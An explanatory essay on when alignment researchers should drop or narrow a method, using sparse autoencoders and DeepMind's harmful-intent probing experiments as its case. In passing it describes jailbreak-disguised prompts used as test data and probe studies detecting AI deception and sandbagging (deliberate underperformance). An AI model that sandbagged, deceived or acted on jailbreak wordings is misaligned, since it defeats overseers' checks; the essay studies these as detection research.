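# When to drop an alignment method and when to narrow its claims

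## What it means to drop a method, and the example used here

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and to detect when they don't. Most of their methods are only a few years old, and many have produced disappointing results. A group that gets such a result has to decide whether to continue with the method, try another version of it, narrow its claims, or drop it for something else. Other groups then have to decide how to interpret that choice.

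The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a recent and well-documented case. It is a small network that rewrites a language model's internal state as a few active "features" from a large dictionary, in the hope that people can read the features where they could not read the original. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies how models work on the inside, announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". In the announcement, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues added that they did not think SAEs were useless and would keep them as a tool. Retellings of the announcement were harsher. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso reports that people now tell him SAEs don't work, implying that he should find another topic. He calls this an overcorrection, although SAEs had not helped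 in his own interpretability research. But he also describes the announcement in stronger terms than the team used, saying it was "stopping work" on SAEs when the team had written that it was not committing to giving them up.

### Four responses to a bad result

A method is a general technique, such as decomposing a model's internal state into sparse features. An implementation is one concrete version of a method, with its own architecture, training data, settings and way of applying it. Experiments test only implementations, so any conclusion about the method requires further argument.

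The most limited response is to treat a specific claim as refuted. The DeepMind team expected a classifier reading only a few SAE features to hold up better on unfamiliar data than one reading the model's whole internal state, but the opposite happened in its experiment. This result counts against that expectation and leaves other claims open.

Narrowing means keeping the method but claiming less for it. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that adding SAEs to a set of simpler classifiers brought no consistent gain, but wrote that they could not discount the usefulness of SAEs on other tasks. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they thought that SAEs in their current form needed more successful applications to justify further work, but that a researcher with a promising idea could still reasonably pursue some future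 form. In *Position*, a 2026 conference paper, Peng, Movva and colleagues narrow the claim by task, arguing that SAEs may be less effective for acting on concepts a researcher already knows, but are especially powerful for discovering concepts nobody has named.

Deprioritizing a method means giving it less effort than before, without necessarily judging it useless. The decision depends on what else a team could do with its time, so a team can deprioritize a method that works if another one works better or takes less effort. Smith and colleagues preferred to compare versions of a model to see what training changed, study models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and interpret models that reason at length before they answer. They said they might return to SAEs if they saw an especially important and tractable research direction, or real progress on their known defects.

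Abandoning a method means stopping work on it with no plan to return. Garriga-Alonso's example is the group around Lee Sharkey, which gave up on SAEs because of its theoretical views about how models represent concepts. The group then pursued the same purpose by decomposing a model's weights, the numbers fixed by training.

"SAEs don't work" fits none of these responses well. It sounds like a refutation but doesn't specify which claim is false. A listener can take it as a reason to abandon the method without learning which task the SAE failed at or which competing method it was compared with.

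### Overcorrection in belief and in effort

Overcorrection happens when people come to think a method is worse than the evidence shows, or when too few people keep working on it, given what the work might yield and the resources it requires.

Either can happen without the other. Researchers may tell each other that a method is worthless while students, existing code and half-finished projects keep a reasonable amount of work going. There are signs of this with SAEs. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three language models to test whether the more readable ones are also better for controlling a model's behaviour. The paper shows that work continued after the DeepMind team had cut back, though one paper cannot establish that the remaining effort was sufficient. The opposite case can occur without anyone holding a false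 belief. If every team correctly judges that SAEs are modestly useful but has a slightly better idea for its own next project, all of them will leave, and the questions that only SAE research could answer will go unanswered.

A large drop in the effort spent on a method is not necessarily an overcorrection, because the field may have over-invested in it, as Smith and colleagues suspected it had in SAEs. To take invented numbers, if a hundred people were working on a method that needed forty, a drop to forty would be a correction, and only a further drop would be an overcorrection. Nobody has published a credible figure for how many people should work on SAEs. Overcorrection in effort is therefore harder to demonstrate than overcorrection in belief. A critic can compare an exaggerated belief with the published results, but a complaint about missing effort rests on a guess about experiments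 that nobody ran.

Whether to drop a method also depends on who is deciding. A single team has a fixed number of people with particular skills, and it cannot back every plausible idea. A field can back several at once, and has good reason to when nobody knows which will succeed, so a choice that is right for one team may be a poor rule for everybody. The DeepMind announcement contained both a decision about the team's own work and a more tentative opinion about the field's investment. The opinion needs different support because it depends on how much other people were doing, which experiments on SAEs cannot measure. In December 2025 the same team went further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, calling on more researchers who shared its goals to adopt its new approach "on the margin". This is advice about where the next researcher should go, and it is compatible with some researchers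 staying where they are.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, usually thousands of them, called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes activations as encoding the model's internal state in a form that is opaque to a human reader.

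Studying one neuron at a time often works badly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a model represents more features than it has neurons by encoding each feature as a combination of many neurons, which makes each feature a direction in the space of activations. Because directions can overlap, there can be far more of them than neurons. The SAE is meant to recover the separate directions from the mixture.

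In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata questions whether there is a mixture to undo. He attributes the muddle in one early image model mostly to flaws in its architecture and weak inspection tools. He reports that with ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer become easy to interpret. He offers the wider conclusion, which includes language models, as a working hypothesis. If it holds, much of the original reason for building SAEs disappears, regardless of how well they perform.

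An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list h, and the decoder turns h back into an approximation x′ of the original:

h = f(W_E(x − b_D) + b_E)

x′ = W_D h + b_D

Here x is a list of d numbers and h is a list of m numbers, with m much larger than d. The encoder subtracts b_D, a learned offset that serves as a centre point for the activations. It then multiplies the result by the matrix W_E, whose m rows each measure how strongly one feature is present, and adds b_E, which adjusts the threshold for each feature. The function f sets most of the results to zero. Two common choices are ReLU, which zeroes negative values, and TopK, which keeps only the k largest values. Each entry of h is a latent, one feature in the SAE's dictionary. The decoder matrix W_D holds one direction per latent. To rebuild the activation, the decoder multiplies each active latent's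 direction by the latent's value, sums the results, and adds b_D.

Training needs no labels. It adjusts the matrices and offsets to reduce a quantity such as

‖x − x′‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second, the sum of the absolute values in h, is a penalty for using many latents or using them strongly. The number λ sets the balance. (With TopK, k does much the same job.)

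A toy case shows why sparsity is needed. Each activation has two numbers, and there are three concepts whose directions point 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). The encoder and decoder both use these directions, with the offsets at zero and ReLU as f. If only the first concept is present, at strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). The encoder computes 2, −1 and −1, ReLU sets the negatives to zero, and the decoder returns exactly (2, 0). So two numbers can represent three concepts without loss, provided only one concept is present at a time. If the first two concepts are present together at strength 1, the encoder identifies both but gives each a strength of ½, so the reconstruction is half the correct size. If all three are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, so the encoder can't recover any of them.

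Real SAEs face the same tension on a far larger scale. Without pressure towards sparsity, a large enough dictionary can copy the activation almost perfectly by switching on many latents at once, but the result is no easier to interpret. With too much pressure, few latents are active and information is lost. Garriga-Alonso estimates that current SAEs explain about 80 percent of the variance. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that an SAE fails to separate the model's underlying features unless the average number of latents active per token is right. When that number is too low, the SAE blends features that tend to occur together, because blending improves the reconstruction. A researcher who found muddled latents in such an SAE would have learned more about the choice of that number than about SAEs as a method.

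Training also doesn't label the latents. A person, or more often another language model, reads the passages on which a latent is active and writes a description. Nobody has an independent list of a model's true features to check the result against, which is the problem Smith and colleagues started from. Good reconstruction doesn't show that a dictionary has found the true features, because different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well.

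### Probes, steering and the tasks for comparing them

The chief rival to the SAE in this story is much simpler. A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to read one concept from a model's activations. For a concept such as harmful intent, the researcher collects harmful and harmless requests, records the activations they produce, and fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that

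p = σ(w·x + b)

comes out near 1 for the harmful requests and near 0 for the others, σ being a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. A probe yields one direction for one concept and is cheap to train. It also requires somebody to have thought of the concept and to have found examples of it. An SAE yields thousands of directions with no labels, at a large cost before anyone can use it.

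Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction v to its activations while it runs, so that an activation x becomes x + αv, where α sets the strength. The direction may come from an SAE's decoder, a probe, or another source. In 2024 Anthropic briefly released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its language model in which engineers had turned up an SAE latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model mentioned the bridge constantly. This showed that the latent affected behaviour, but not that an SAE was the best way to get the effect, since a written instruction to keep mentioning the bridge might have worked as well.

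Such an instruction would be a baseline, the simpler or established alternative against which researchers compare a method. They compare the two on a downstream task, which is a task whose success they can measure without reference to the method. Detecting harmful requests is a downstream task, whereas producing latents that look interpretable is not. An out-of-distribution test uses data that differ in kind from the training data, such as requests disguised by a trick that does not appear in the training data. It checks whether the classifier has learned the concept or only patterns specific to one dataset.

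In a known-concept task, the researcher already knows which concept to detect or change, while a discovery task involves looking for concepts or causes that nobody has named yet. The DeepMind team's experiment was a known-concept task with an out-of-distribution test. Linear probes are a natural baseline for such a task, but they cannot be used in a discovery task until somebody has guessed what to look for.

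### What people hoped SAEs would do

Much of the early excitement about SAEs came from the hope that they could list every concept a model uses, clearly and accurately. An inspector could then search the list for signs of deception or other dangers, including dangers no one had thought of. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, discussed this plan as "enumerative safety" in an exchange about the DeepMind announcement, and came to think that many people had valued SAEs as a step towards it. For the plan to work, the list must leave out nothing important, and its entries must correspond to what the model really computes. Smith and colleagues thought current SAEs were clearly far from this, and doubted that a single set of "true concepts" exists.

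The more modest hope was that interpretability would be a useful tool, since an approximate picture of a model's workings might be enough to track down a strange failure or to tell whether the model is only pretending to share its developers' aims. Marks had held this view for some time, reasoning that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a vague and partial version should be useful already. The DeepMind team reasoned similarly when it looked for something SAEs could do today.

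People who agreed on the modest hope still disagreed about what the tool was for. Marks put only about 35 percent of the expected value of interpretability in finding problems nobody had anticipated. He put most of it in cases where the researcher can name the problem but has no data that isolate it. His example was a classifier that relies on gender when it should not. With an SAE, a researcher can find the latents that track gender and switch them off without any examples labelled by gender. An ordinary linear probe needs those labels, so it cannot attempt this task even though the concept is known. The tasks probes cannot do are therefore not limited to discovery. Marks conceded that deleting gendered words also works well on this task, which made the demonstration less impressive than it had first seemed, but he kept the general argument. One reply was that such cases may be rare in practice,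 because a team willing to put serious effort into interpretability could put the same effort into collecting the missing data.

How much a bad result should change someone's mind depends on which of these hopes they held. Missing or blurred latents nearly ruin an inventory but are only a nuisance in a tool, and Marks accepted that people who had counted on enumerative safety probably needed to change their minds a lot. So part of the disagreement over whether the field overcorrected is about what it had been hoping for.

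In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues and a team at Anthropic under Bricken published the papers that started the wave of SAE research on language models. Enthusiasm peaked in May 2024 with Anthropic's larger study and Golden Gate Claude, though *EIS XIII*, a critical review of that study, argued at the time that nobody had yet shown SAEs to be competitive on tasks that could improve safety. The DeepMind announcement followed in March 2025. In December 2025 the same team reported a wider turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering of models. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, from decomposing models into interpretable components towards work likely to help safety within about 18 months. Both later changes concern a whole research programme in which SAEs were one of the methods, so neither is a judgement on SAEs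 alone.

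## What a single negative result rules out

The DeepMind team's probing experiment of March 2025 tested a prediction about how classifiers fail on unfamiliar data. A classifier may learn the true signal, spurious correlations, or noise. Spurious correlations hold throughout one source of data but fail elsewhere, as when only the harmful prompts in a collection end in brackets. Noise consists of accidental patterns in the training examples that disappear in any fresh sample. With enough data, noise stops mattering, so success on unfamiliar data depends on whether the classifier relies on the signal or on spurious correlations.

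Smith and colleagues predicted that sparse SAE probes would have no advantage over dense probes on familiar data but might generalize better to unfamiliar data. They assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger, violence and the phrasing typical of people trying to misuse a model. If an SAE gave each of these concepts its own latent, a probe limited to a handful of latents would have less room to absorb spurious patterns than a dense probe, which uses every number in the activation.

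### How the team ran the test

The harmful prompts came from HarmBench, a public collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The team disguised some harmful prompts with jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. It also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for example by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous text. The team labeled each prompt by the user's intent, so a harmful request was still labeled harmful if the jailbreak worked and the model answered it.

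For the out-of-distribution test, the team changed both the sources and the disguises. The new prompts came from AdvBench (another set of harmful requests), a benchmark of innocent requests that models often refuse by mistake, and an internal chat dataset. Two jailbreaks and two of the harmless disguises appeared only in this test. Those harmless disguises asked the model to repeat a text in capitals or to list synonyms for its key words. Where jailbreaks varied in strength, the team trained on the weaker ones to make the test harder. The team used 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples from the same sources, and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

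The team used Gemma 2 9B IT, a Google model with nine billion parameters, tuned for conversation. They probed layer 20, where their results were most reliable, and took each feature's highest value across the tokens of a prompt. They started with SAEs from Gemma Scope, their own public collection, and also finetuned versions on chat data because the originals had not been trained on real conversations.

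### What the team found

The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Probes on a single latent performed much worse and could not fit the training data. Finetuning the SAEs on chat closed about half the gap to the dense probe, and the best single latent from a finetuned SAE sometimes came close to the dense probe.

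Probes on several latents did better, but Smith and colleagues' summary makes the remaining shortfall sound larger than their detailed results do. According to the summary, a probe needs about 20 latents to fit the training data and then does "distinctly worse" out of distribution. In the detailed results, the gap with the dense probe largely closes with five or more latents, although a small one usually remains. Either way the prediction failed, because the sparse probes transferred worse than the dense probe.

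The team also passed each activation through an SAE and trained a dense probe on the reconstruction. This probe could use everything the SAE had preserved, so its losses cannot come from a limit on the number of latents. Performance barely fell on familiar test data, by 0.0018 with the original SAEs and 0.0024 with the finetuned ones. It fell noticeably out of distribution, by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the finetuned ones.

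Smith and colleagues took this as a sign that SAEs discard information relevant to harmful intent. Alternatively, the information may have survived, but the probe learned a direction that worked only for the training prompts. Training a second probe on reconstructions of the unfamiliar prompts would help distinguish these explanations, because a high score would show that the information was still there.

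Yoo and Skapars ran a similar check on a different compression in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026). They reduced the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 100 principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. An ordinary probe trained on role-played deception scored 0.606 at detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. A probe trained on sandbagging examples within the 100 components scored 0.869. The compressed activations still contained the information, so the first probe had failed because it learned the wrong direction.

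### Four explanations

Smith and colleagues offer four explanations for the failed prediction, with different implications for SAEs.

| What may have gone wrong | Where the fault lies | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent, as the datasets define it, is not a simple function of a few concepts in the model | The task, or SAEs as a method | Even a perfect SAE could fail this test |
| The SAEs learned the relevant concepts, but not cleanly | The SAEs used | Better training might help |
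| The SAEs lack some of the relevant concepts | The SAEs used | A more complete dictionary might help |
| The SAEs represent spurious patterns as well as they represent the true signal | The way the probe used the latents | Somebody would have to remove the misleading latents |

If the SAEs failed because of the concept itself, the problem could lie with either the method or the task. People want to detect harmful intent, so it is a serious limitation of the method if even good SAEs do not isolate such concepts. But the concept may also be vague and depend on the values of whoever wrote the labels. In that case, the test required SAEs to find something that we should not expect the model to represent separately. As the team noted, a linear probe generalized very well on this concept, which counts against the second reading.

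The two explanations that attribute the negative result to the particular SAEs used are the most hopeful for the method. The gains from chat finetuning give them some support, since changing only the training data improved the result. If misleading latents were the problem, removing them by hand might make SAE probes competitive. The team had in effect done some of this already by using SAEs to find and remove spurious patterns in the data, which also helped the dense probe. The team guessed that several of the explanations were true at once.

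These explanations are hard to separate on a real model because nobody knows its true concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) therefore used artificial activations, made by mixing known concepts into a smaller number of dimensions, and tested classifiers on combinations of concepts that were absent from training. Solving for the active concepts separately on each input with the true dictionary gave an accuracy of about 0.97 on the new combinations, so the task was solvable. The same procedure with a dictionary learned by an SAE did little better than the SAE's own encoder, so the main fault lay in the directions the SAE had learned.

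This is good evidence that faulty dictionaries can cause failures on unfamiliar data, but it cannot show that they caused the failure in Gemma 2. The label in the artificial task depended on a single known concept, so the task didn't test the possibility that the label has no simple relation to the model's concepts.

### The objection from a perfect SAE

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the DeepMind post, defended the experiment as evidence about two of the original hopes for SAEs, that they would represent concepts crisply and break activations down completely. He argued that an SAE that did both should have worked better on this task. Marks disagreed. He expected that sparse probes might not generalize much better than dense ones even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly. In his view, the experiment tested the claim that classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible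 concepts. That claim could be false however good SAEs are, and he thought the arguments for it had been fairly weak from the start.

Even if an SAE is perfect, a sparse probe on its latents could do worse than a dense probe on unfamiliar data. Suppose a model has a separate, clean concept for each of a hundred kinds of harmful request, and the training prompts cover twenty of them. A sparse probe learns the latents for those twenty and misses the other eighty. If the directions for the hundred concepts partly overlap, a dense probe can learn what they share and recognize many of the kinds missing from training.

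In reply, Nanda put more weight on usefulness. People care about detecting harmful intent, so if probes can do it and SAEs cannot, he counted that against SAEs regardless of the reason. He would have accepted slightly worse SAE probes, but thought a major gap meant the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. He added that his team disagreed about how much this experiment should change anyone's mind, and that his own change of view also rested on several other results. Arthur Conmy, a co-author, agreed with most of Marks's points. He had become more pessimistic about interpretability in general, but still thought SAEs were producing too little for the effort invested in them.

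Marks has the stronger argument about what the experiment tested. Smith and colleagues admitted that they were no longer sure the best possible SAE should outperform a linear probe on unfamiliar data. Nanda's reply gives a team that needs a harmful-intent detector today a good reason to choose a linear probe, but it is weaker evidence on whether a better SAE would close the gap. His point about the size of the gap is also strongest for single latents, since the detailed results for five or more latents are fairly near the "close but worse" performance he would have accepted.

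Marks also described a test he would consider fair, in which a person uses their understanding of the latents to decide which ones the probe may use. DeepMind chose the latents for its probes by statistical rules, regardless of whether anyone could understand them. Yoo and Skapars ran a test similar to the one Marks proposed, using principal components instead of SAE latents. A language model described each of the 100 components and rated how well it would carry over to other settings, without seeing any examples from those settings. A probe on the 19 highest-rated components raised AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on deceptive reports about insider trading, and from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. A probe on the 19 components with the most variance did much worse on both. The study used one model and one training set, and the sandbagging gain is small, but the results suggest that restricting a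 probe can help when the restriction is based on what the directions mean.

### Whether SAE probes were bound to lose

A commenter on the post suspected that the comparison was unfair from the start. Because an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, the commenter argued, its latents contain strictly less information than the activations. The latents are also "basically linear", so a probe on them can learn only a subset of the functions available to a linear probe. If this argument were sufficient, the experiment could have had only one outcome, and nobody should have learned anything about SAEs from it.

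The point about information is largely right, because the encoder computes the latents from the activation and can't add information. The point about functions holds for a single latent that passes through a simple threshold such as ReLU. Such a latent exceeds a given cut-off exactly when a linear function of the activation does, so a linear probe can copy any yes-or-no decision based on that latent.

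With several latents, the argument fails because the threshold is non-linear. The toy dictionary from the previous section had three concepts, with directions (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). Suppose a prompt is harmful if exactly one of these concepts is present, at strength 1, and harmless if none is, which gives the activation (0, 0). The three latents add up to 1 for every harmful prompt and to 0 for the harmless one, so a cut-off of ½ separates them. No linear probe on the activations can do this, because the three harmful activations average to (0, 0). Any linear probe therefore gives the harmless prompt the average of the three harmful scores, so at least one harmful prompt scores no higher than the harmless one.

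Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue more generally that, under superposition, a boundary that is linear in the concepts may be non-linear in the activations. SAE probes may therefore have an advantage that the commenter overlooked. The March experiment could hardly have revealed it, because a linear boundary already classified almost everything correctly.

The argument is also wrong about unfamiliar data, where having less information is a handicap for a probe but does not determine how well it does. A probe that can learn more functions can also learn more of the wrong ones, which is why the team expected a restriction to help. The 19 components that Yoo and Skapars selected contain less information than the full activations, and a probe on them can learn only a subset of the linear functions, but it still transferred better.

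The commenter's stronger point was that a latent might track a concept that agrees with the benchmark's labels 98 percent of the time without being quite the same, which the commenter called "schmarmful intent". A probe on that latent would score lower on the benchmark, but if the model uses that concept, somebody trying to understand the model should want to find it. The commenter suggested that it would count more against SAEs if they failed to predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request. The model's actions would determine the right answer in that test, so a mismatch between its concepts and the labellers' would matter less.

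### One failed prediction and many assumptions

Philosophers of science call the general difficulty the Duhem-Quine problem, after the physicist and historian Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, quotes Duhem's statement of it from the early twentieth century, that a physicist can test "only a whole group of hypotheses", never one in isolation. If a thermometer gives a reading that thermodynamics forbids, for example, the thermometer may be broken. *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse*, which uses this example, puts the structure in a formula:

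(H and A₁ and … and Aₙ) implies P

The hypothesis of interest, H, and the auxiliary assumptions, the A's, together imply the prediction P. If P turns out false, it follows only that H or at least one of the A's is false.

In the DeepMind experiment, H was that a probe limited to a few of the model's concepts generalizes better than a dense probe. To get from there to the prediction, the team also had to assume that:

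- harmful intent is a simple function of a few concepts the model uses;
- the SAEs contain those concepts and separate them cleanly;
- the procedure for choosing latents finds those concepts in preference to spurious patterns;
- the layer and the way of combining tokens suit SAE probes as well as dense ones;
- the labels mean the same thing in the training data and in the unfamiliar data;
- the dense probe leaves room for improvement.

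The last assumption was false, because no other method could have noticeably beaten a score of 0.999. Yoo and Skapars treated one of their own comparisons as uninformative for this reason, even though its baseline had reached only 0.874. The SAE probes' shortfall was real, since there was plenty of room to score below the baseline. But the part of the prediction about the probes doing better could hardly have come true on these data.

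A negative result does not require researchers to doubt the hypothesis and every auxiliary assumption equally. *Model Choice and Crucial Tests* (2018), a study of the discovery of the Higgs boson, describes how particle physicists compare rival hypotheses under identical auxiliary assumptions and test each of those assumptions separately, under several conditions.

A little arithmetic shows why this works. Let p be the probability that H is true before the experiment and q the probability that all the auxiliary assumptions hold. Suppose that the two are independent and that the prediction comes true only if H and all the assumptions are true. After a failure, the probability of H is

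p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that p is 0.7. If the assumptions are doubtful, with q at 0.3, a failure lowers the probability of H only to 0.62. If earlier tests have raised q to 0.8, the same failure lowers it to 0.32. A negative result is therefore stronger evidence against a method when researchers have checked the other assumptions first.

The DeepMind team checked several of its assumptions. It trained SAEs from scratch on chat data as well as finetuning the old ones. It reset some latents before finetuning so that they could learn new features, and it added the probe's training prompts to the finetuning data. None of these variations made a clear difference once an SAE had been trained on real conversations, though the team said noise might have hidden one. It also compared two rules for choosing latents and two ways of reading the prompt, with similar results.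 These checks make missing chat data and an unlucky selection rule less likely explanations for the negative result, but it is still unclear whether the model has a simple concept of harmful intent.

### Other models and other data

Generalizing from a single experiment also assumes that its model and data are typical. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested this on a closely related task, detecting malicious prompts. It held out each of 17 datasets in turn, trained probes on the rest of the collection, and tested them on the held-out dataset. On Llama-3.1-8B, raw activations beat SAE latents, as in DeepMind's experiment, with a pooled AUROC of 0.912 against 0.838. On Gemma-3-27B the order reversed, and the SAE probe classified 76.2 percent of prompts correctly against 68.3 percent for the raw probe. The study is not an exact repeat of DeepMind's, because its SAE probes were not limited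 to a few latents, but it shows that the better method can depend on the model and the SAE.

Even on Llama, the result depended on the dataset. The SAE probe was more accurate than the raw probe on nine of the 17 held-out datasets, often by a small margin, but its average accuracy was lower because it did very badly on a few. On one large set of attacks hidden in emails and other documents, it got 26 percent right, against 63 percent for the raw probe. A researcher who had tested on only one of these datasets could have found either probe more accurate.

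The dense probe's performance also depends on the data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the activations of several models and found that accuracy was above 98 percent on familiar data but fell sharply on unfamiliar data. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one classifier recognized only 29 percent of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 42 percent of those in AdvBench, both of which DeepMind had also used. Further tests suggested that the classifiers had learned typical phrasings and trigger words more than harmfulness. DeepMind had trained on HarmBench itself, removed formatting differences and included harmless prompts that looked harmful, which may explain much of the difference in results.

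Google DeepMind later ran into a version of this problem in its own products. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts failed on very long ones. They needed new probe designs and more varied training data to make the probes generalize broadly. Google then put probes of this kind into use. So the positive finding from March, that linear probes work extremely well, needs its scope stated as much as the negative one does.

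### How to state a negative result

A useful report of a negative result specifies the task, model, implementation and baseline, and the claim the result contradicts. The table gives these details for the DeepMind experiment and the Llama result in the later study.

| | Smith and colleagues | Fomin, Llama result |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Detect harmful intent under new jailbreaks and in new datasets | Detect malicious prompts from a dataset absent from training |
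| Model | Gemma 2 9B IT, layer 20 | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Implementation | Probes on up to 50 latents from Gemma Scope SAEs, with and without chat finetuning | A probe on the latents of one public SAE, layer 27 |
| Baseline | Dense linear probe on the same layer, AUROC 0.999 | Linear probe on raw activations, layer 31, AUROC 0.912 |
| Claim contradicted | A probe on a few of these latents transfers better than a dense probe | This SAE's latents transfer better than raw activations |

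The claim needs the most care, because it is where people can most easily mistake a result about one implementation for a verdict on the method. For the DeepMind experiment, a second possible claim is that these SAEs have a single latent for harmful intent as the datasets define it. The evidence against that claim is stronger than the evidence about transfer, because single latents failed even on the training data, where new jailbreaks or datasets could not have caused the failure.

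## Whether the comparison was fair

Both studies in the table compared SAEs with linear probes, and a different baseline could have changed either result. A weak baseline can produce a false success, in which a method beats it without being better than what people would otherwise use. A false failure can occur when the baseline has an unfair advantage, such as more labelled examples or more careful tuning, or when nobody had good reason to expect the method to help with the task.

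A comparison can be unfair even when it treats both methods identically. In 2024 a team at Anthropic led by Bricken reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes on one dataset. To summarize each prompt, the team took the highest value of each latent across all the tokens, and did the same for each number in the raw activations. This makes sense for latents, because a high value suggests that a concept appeared somewhere in the prompt. A single number in a raw activation usually has no such meaning, so a list of the highest values, each perhaps from a different token, is a jumble. Kantamneni and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that pooling raw activations this way worked poorly, so the identical treatment had put the ordinary probes at a disadvantage.

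### The test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had good classifiers. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, ranging from simple ones, such as whether a text contains the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They ran the main experiments on Gemma-2-9B and repeated the central ones on Llama-3.1-8B.

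They called their design a "quiver of arrows". The quiver starts with five kinds of classifier trained on raw activations: logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe), logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees, and a small neural network. For each dataset, the researchers pick the classifier with the best validation score and record its AUROC on separate test data. Then they add SAE probes and repeat the procedure. If B is the set of baselines, S the set of SAE probes, and best(Q) the classifier in a set Q with the highest validation score, then

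gain from SAEs = test score of best(B and S together) − test score of best(B)

The gain can be negative, because an SAE probe may win on the validation data and then do worse on the test data.

The team built each SAE probe by ranking latents by how much their average value differed between positive and negative training examples, keeping the top 16 or 128, and training a logistic regression on them. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the selection procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The team was not surprised, since restricting a probe to meaningful latents should matter little when data are plentiful. It expected SAEs to help under four harder conditions.

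| Condition | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | From 5 to 95 percent of examples positive | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | SAE probe did worse on average than logistic regression |
| Shifted data | Eight datasets with altered test prompts, such as translations or cartoon characters in place of historical figures | SAE probe often generalized worse than logistic regression |

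For label noise and shifted data, the validation examples no longer resembled the test examples, so the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. In the other two conditions, the team used the full quiver. The procedure picked SAE probes on as many as 40 datasets, so these probes had a real chance to raise the average.

The team traced one failure on shifted data to a single latent. The latent for "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on the original English prompts but 0.64 on French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The team also had a language model rank latents by relevance and dropped the least relevant ones. This improved performance on some tasks, but by much less than the move to new data had reduced it.

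### Early gains that disappeared

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels describe their results as "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier. They had wanted SAEs to win, but several of the SAEs' apparent advantages shrank or vanished when they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

SAE probes had seemed to win on some very noisy datasets. But the researchers had compared the best test score of each kind of probe, and the kind with more probes has more chances to get a high score by luck. Suppose eleven probes are equally good, ten of them use SAEs, and their test scores differ only by chance. An SAE probe will then get the highest score ten times out of eleven. When the researchers instead chose between the methods by validation score, as a real user would have to, they could not reliably pick the better one.

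A second apparent advantage of SAE probes was that they could reveal flaws in datasets. In one dataset, a latent that responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation could tell human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts ended in a full stop more often. The researchers thought only SAE probes could have revealed this, until Nanda suggested running the ordinary probe over general text and looking at the tokens it scored highest. They ran it over 2.8 million tokens, and the highest-scoring ones were also mostly punctuation.

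Another latent responded to ungrammatical sentences and often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, an established dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A vote among three language models on 1,000 of the sentences contradicted about a quarter of the labels. The ordinary probe could also point to mislabelled sentences, but the SAE kept part of its advantage, because the single latent agreed with the vote far more often on the sentences where the vote contradicted the label. Their overall accuracy was about the same, however, so the latent must have been worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

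The largest apparent gain came from letting SAE probes read the whole prompt. An SAE probe that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2 percent of datasets. Taking each latent's highest value across all tokens raised the win rate to 19.6 percent, but the baseline still read only the last token. The team then built a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to, and let both the SAE probes and the baselines use either a last-token or a whole-prompt version. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7 percent. The whole-prompt experiments covered 60 datasets, so the 19.6 percent rate represents only about a dozen wins.

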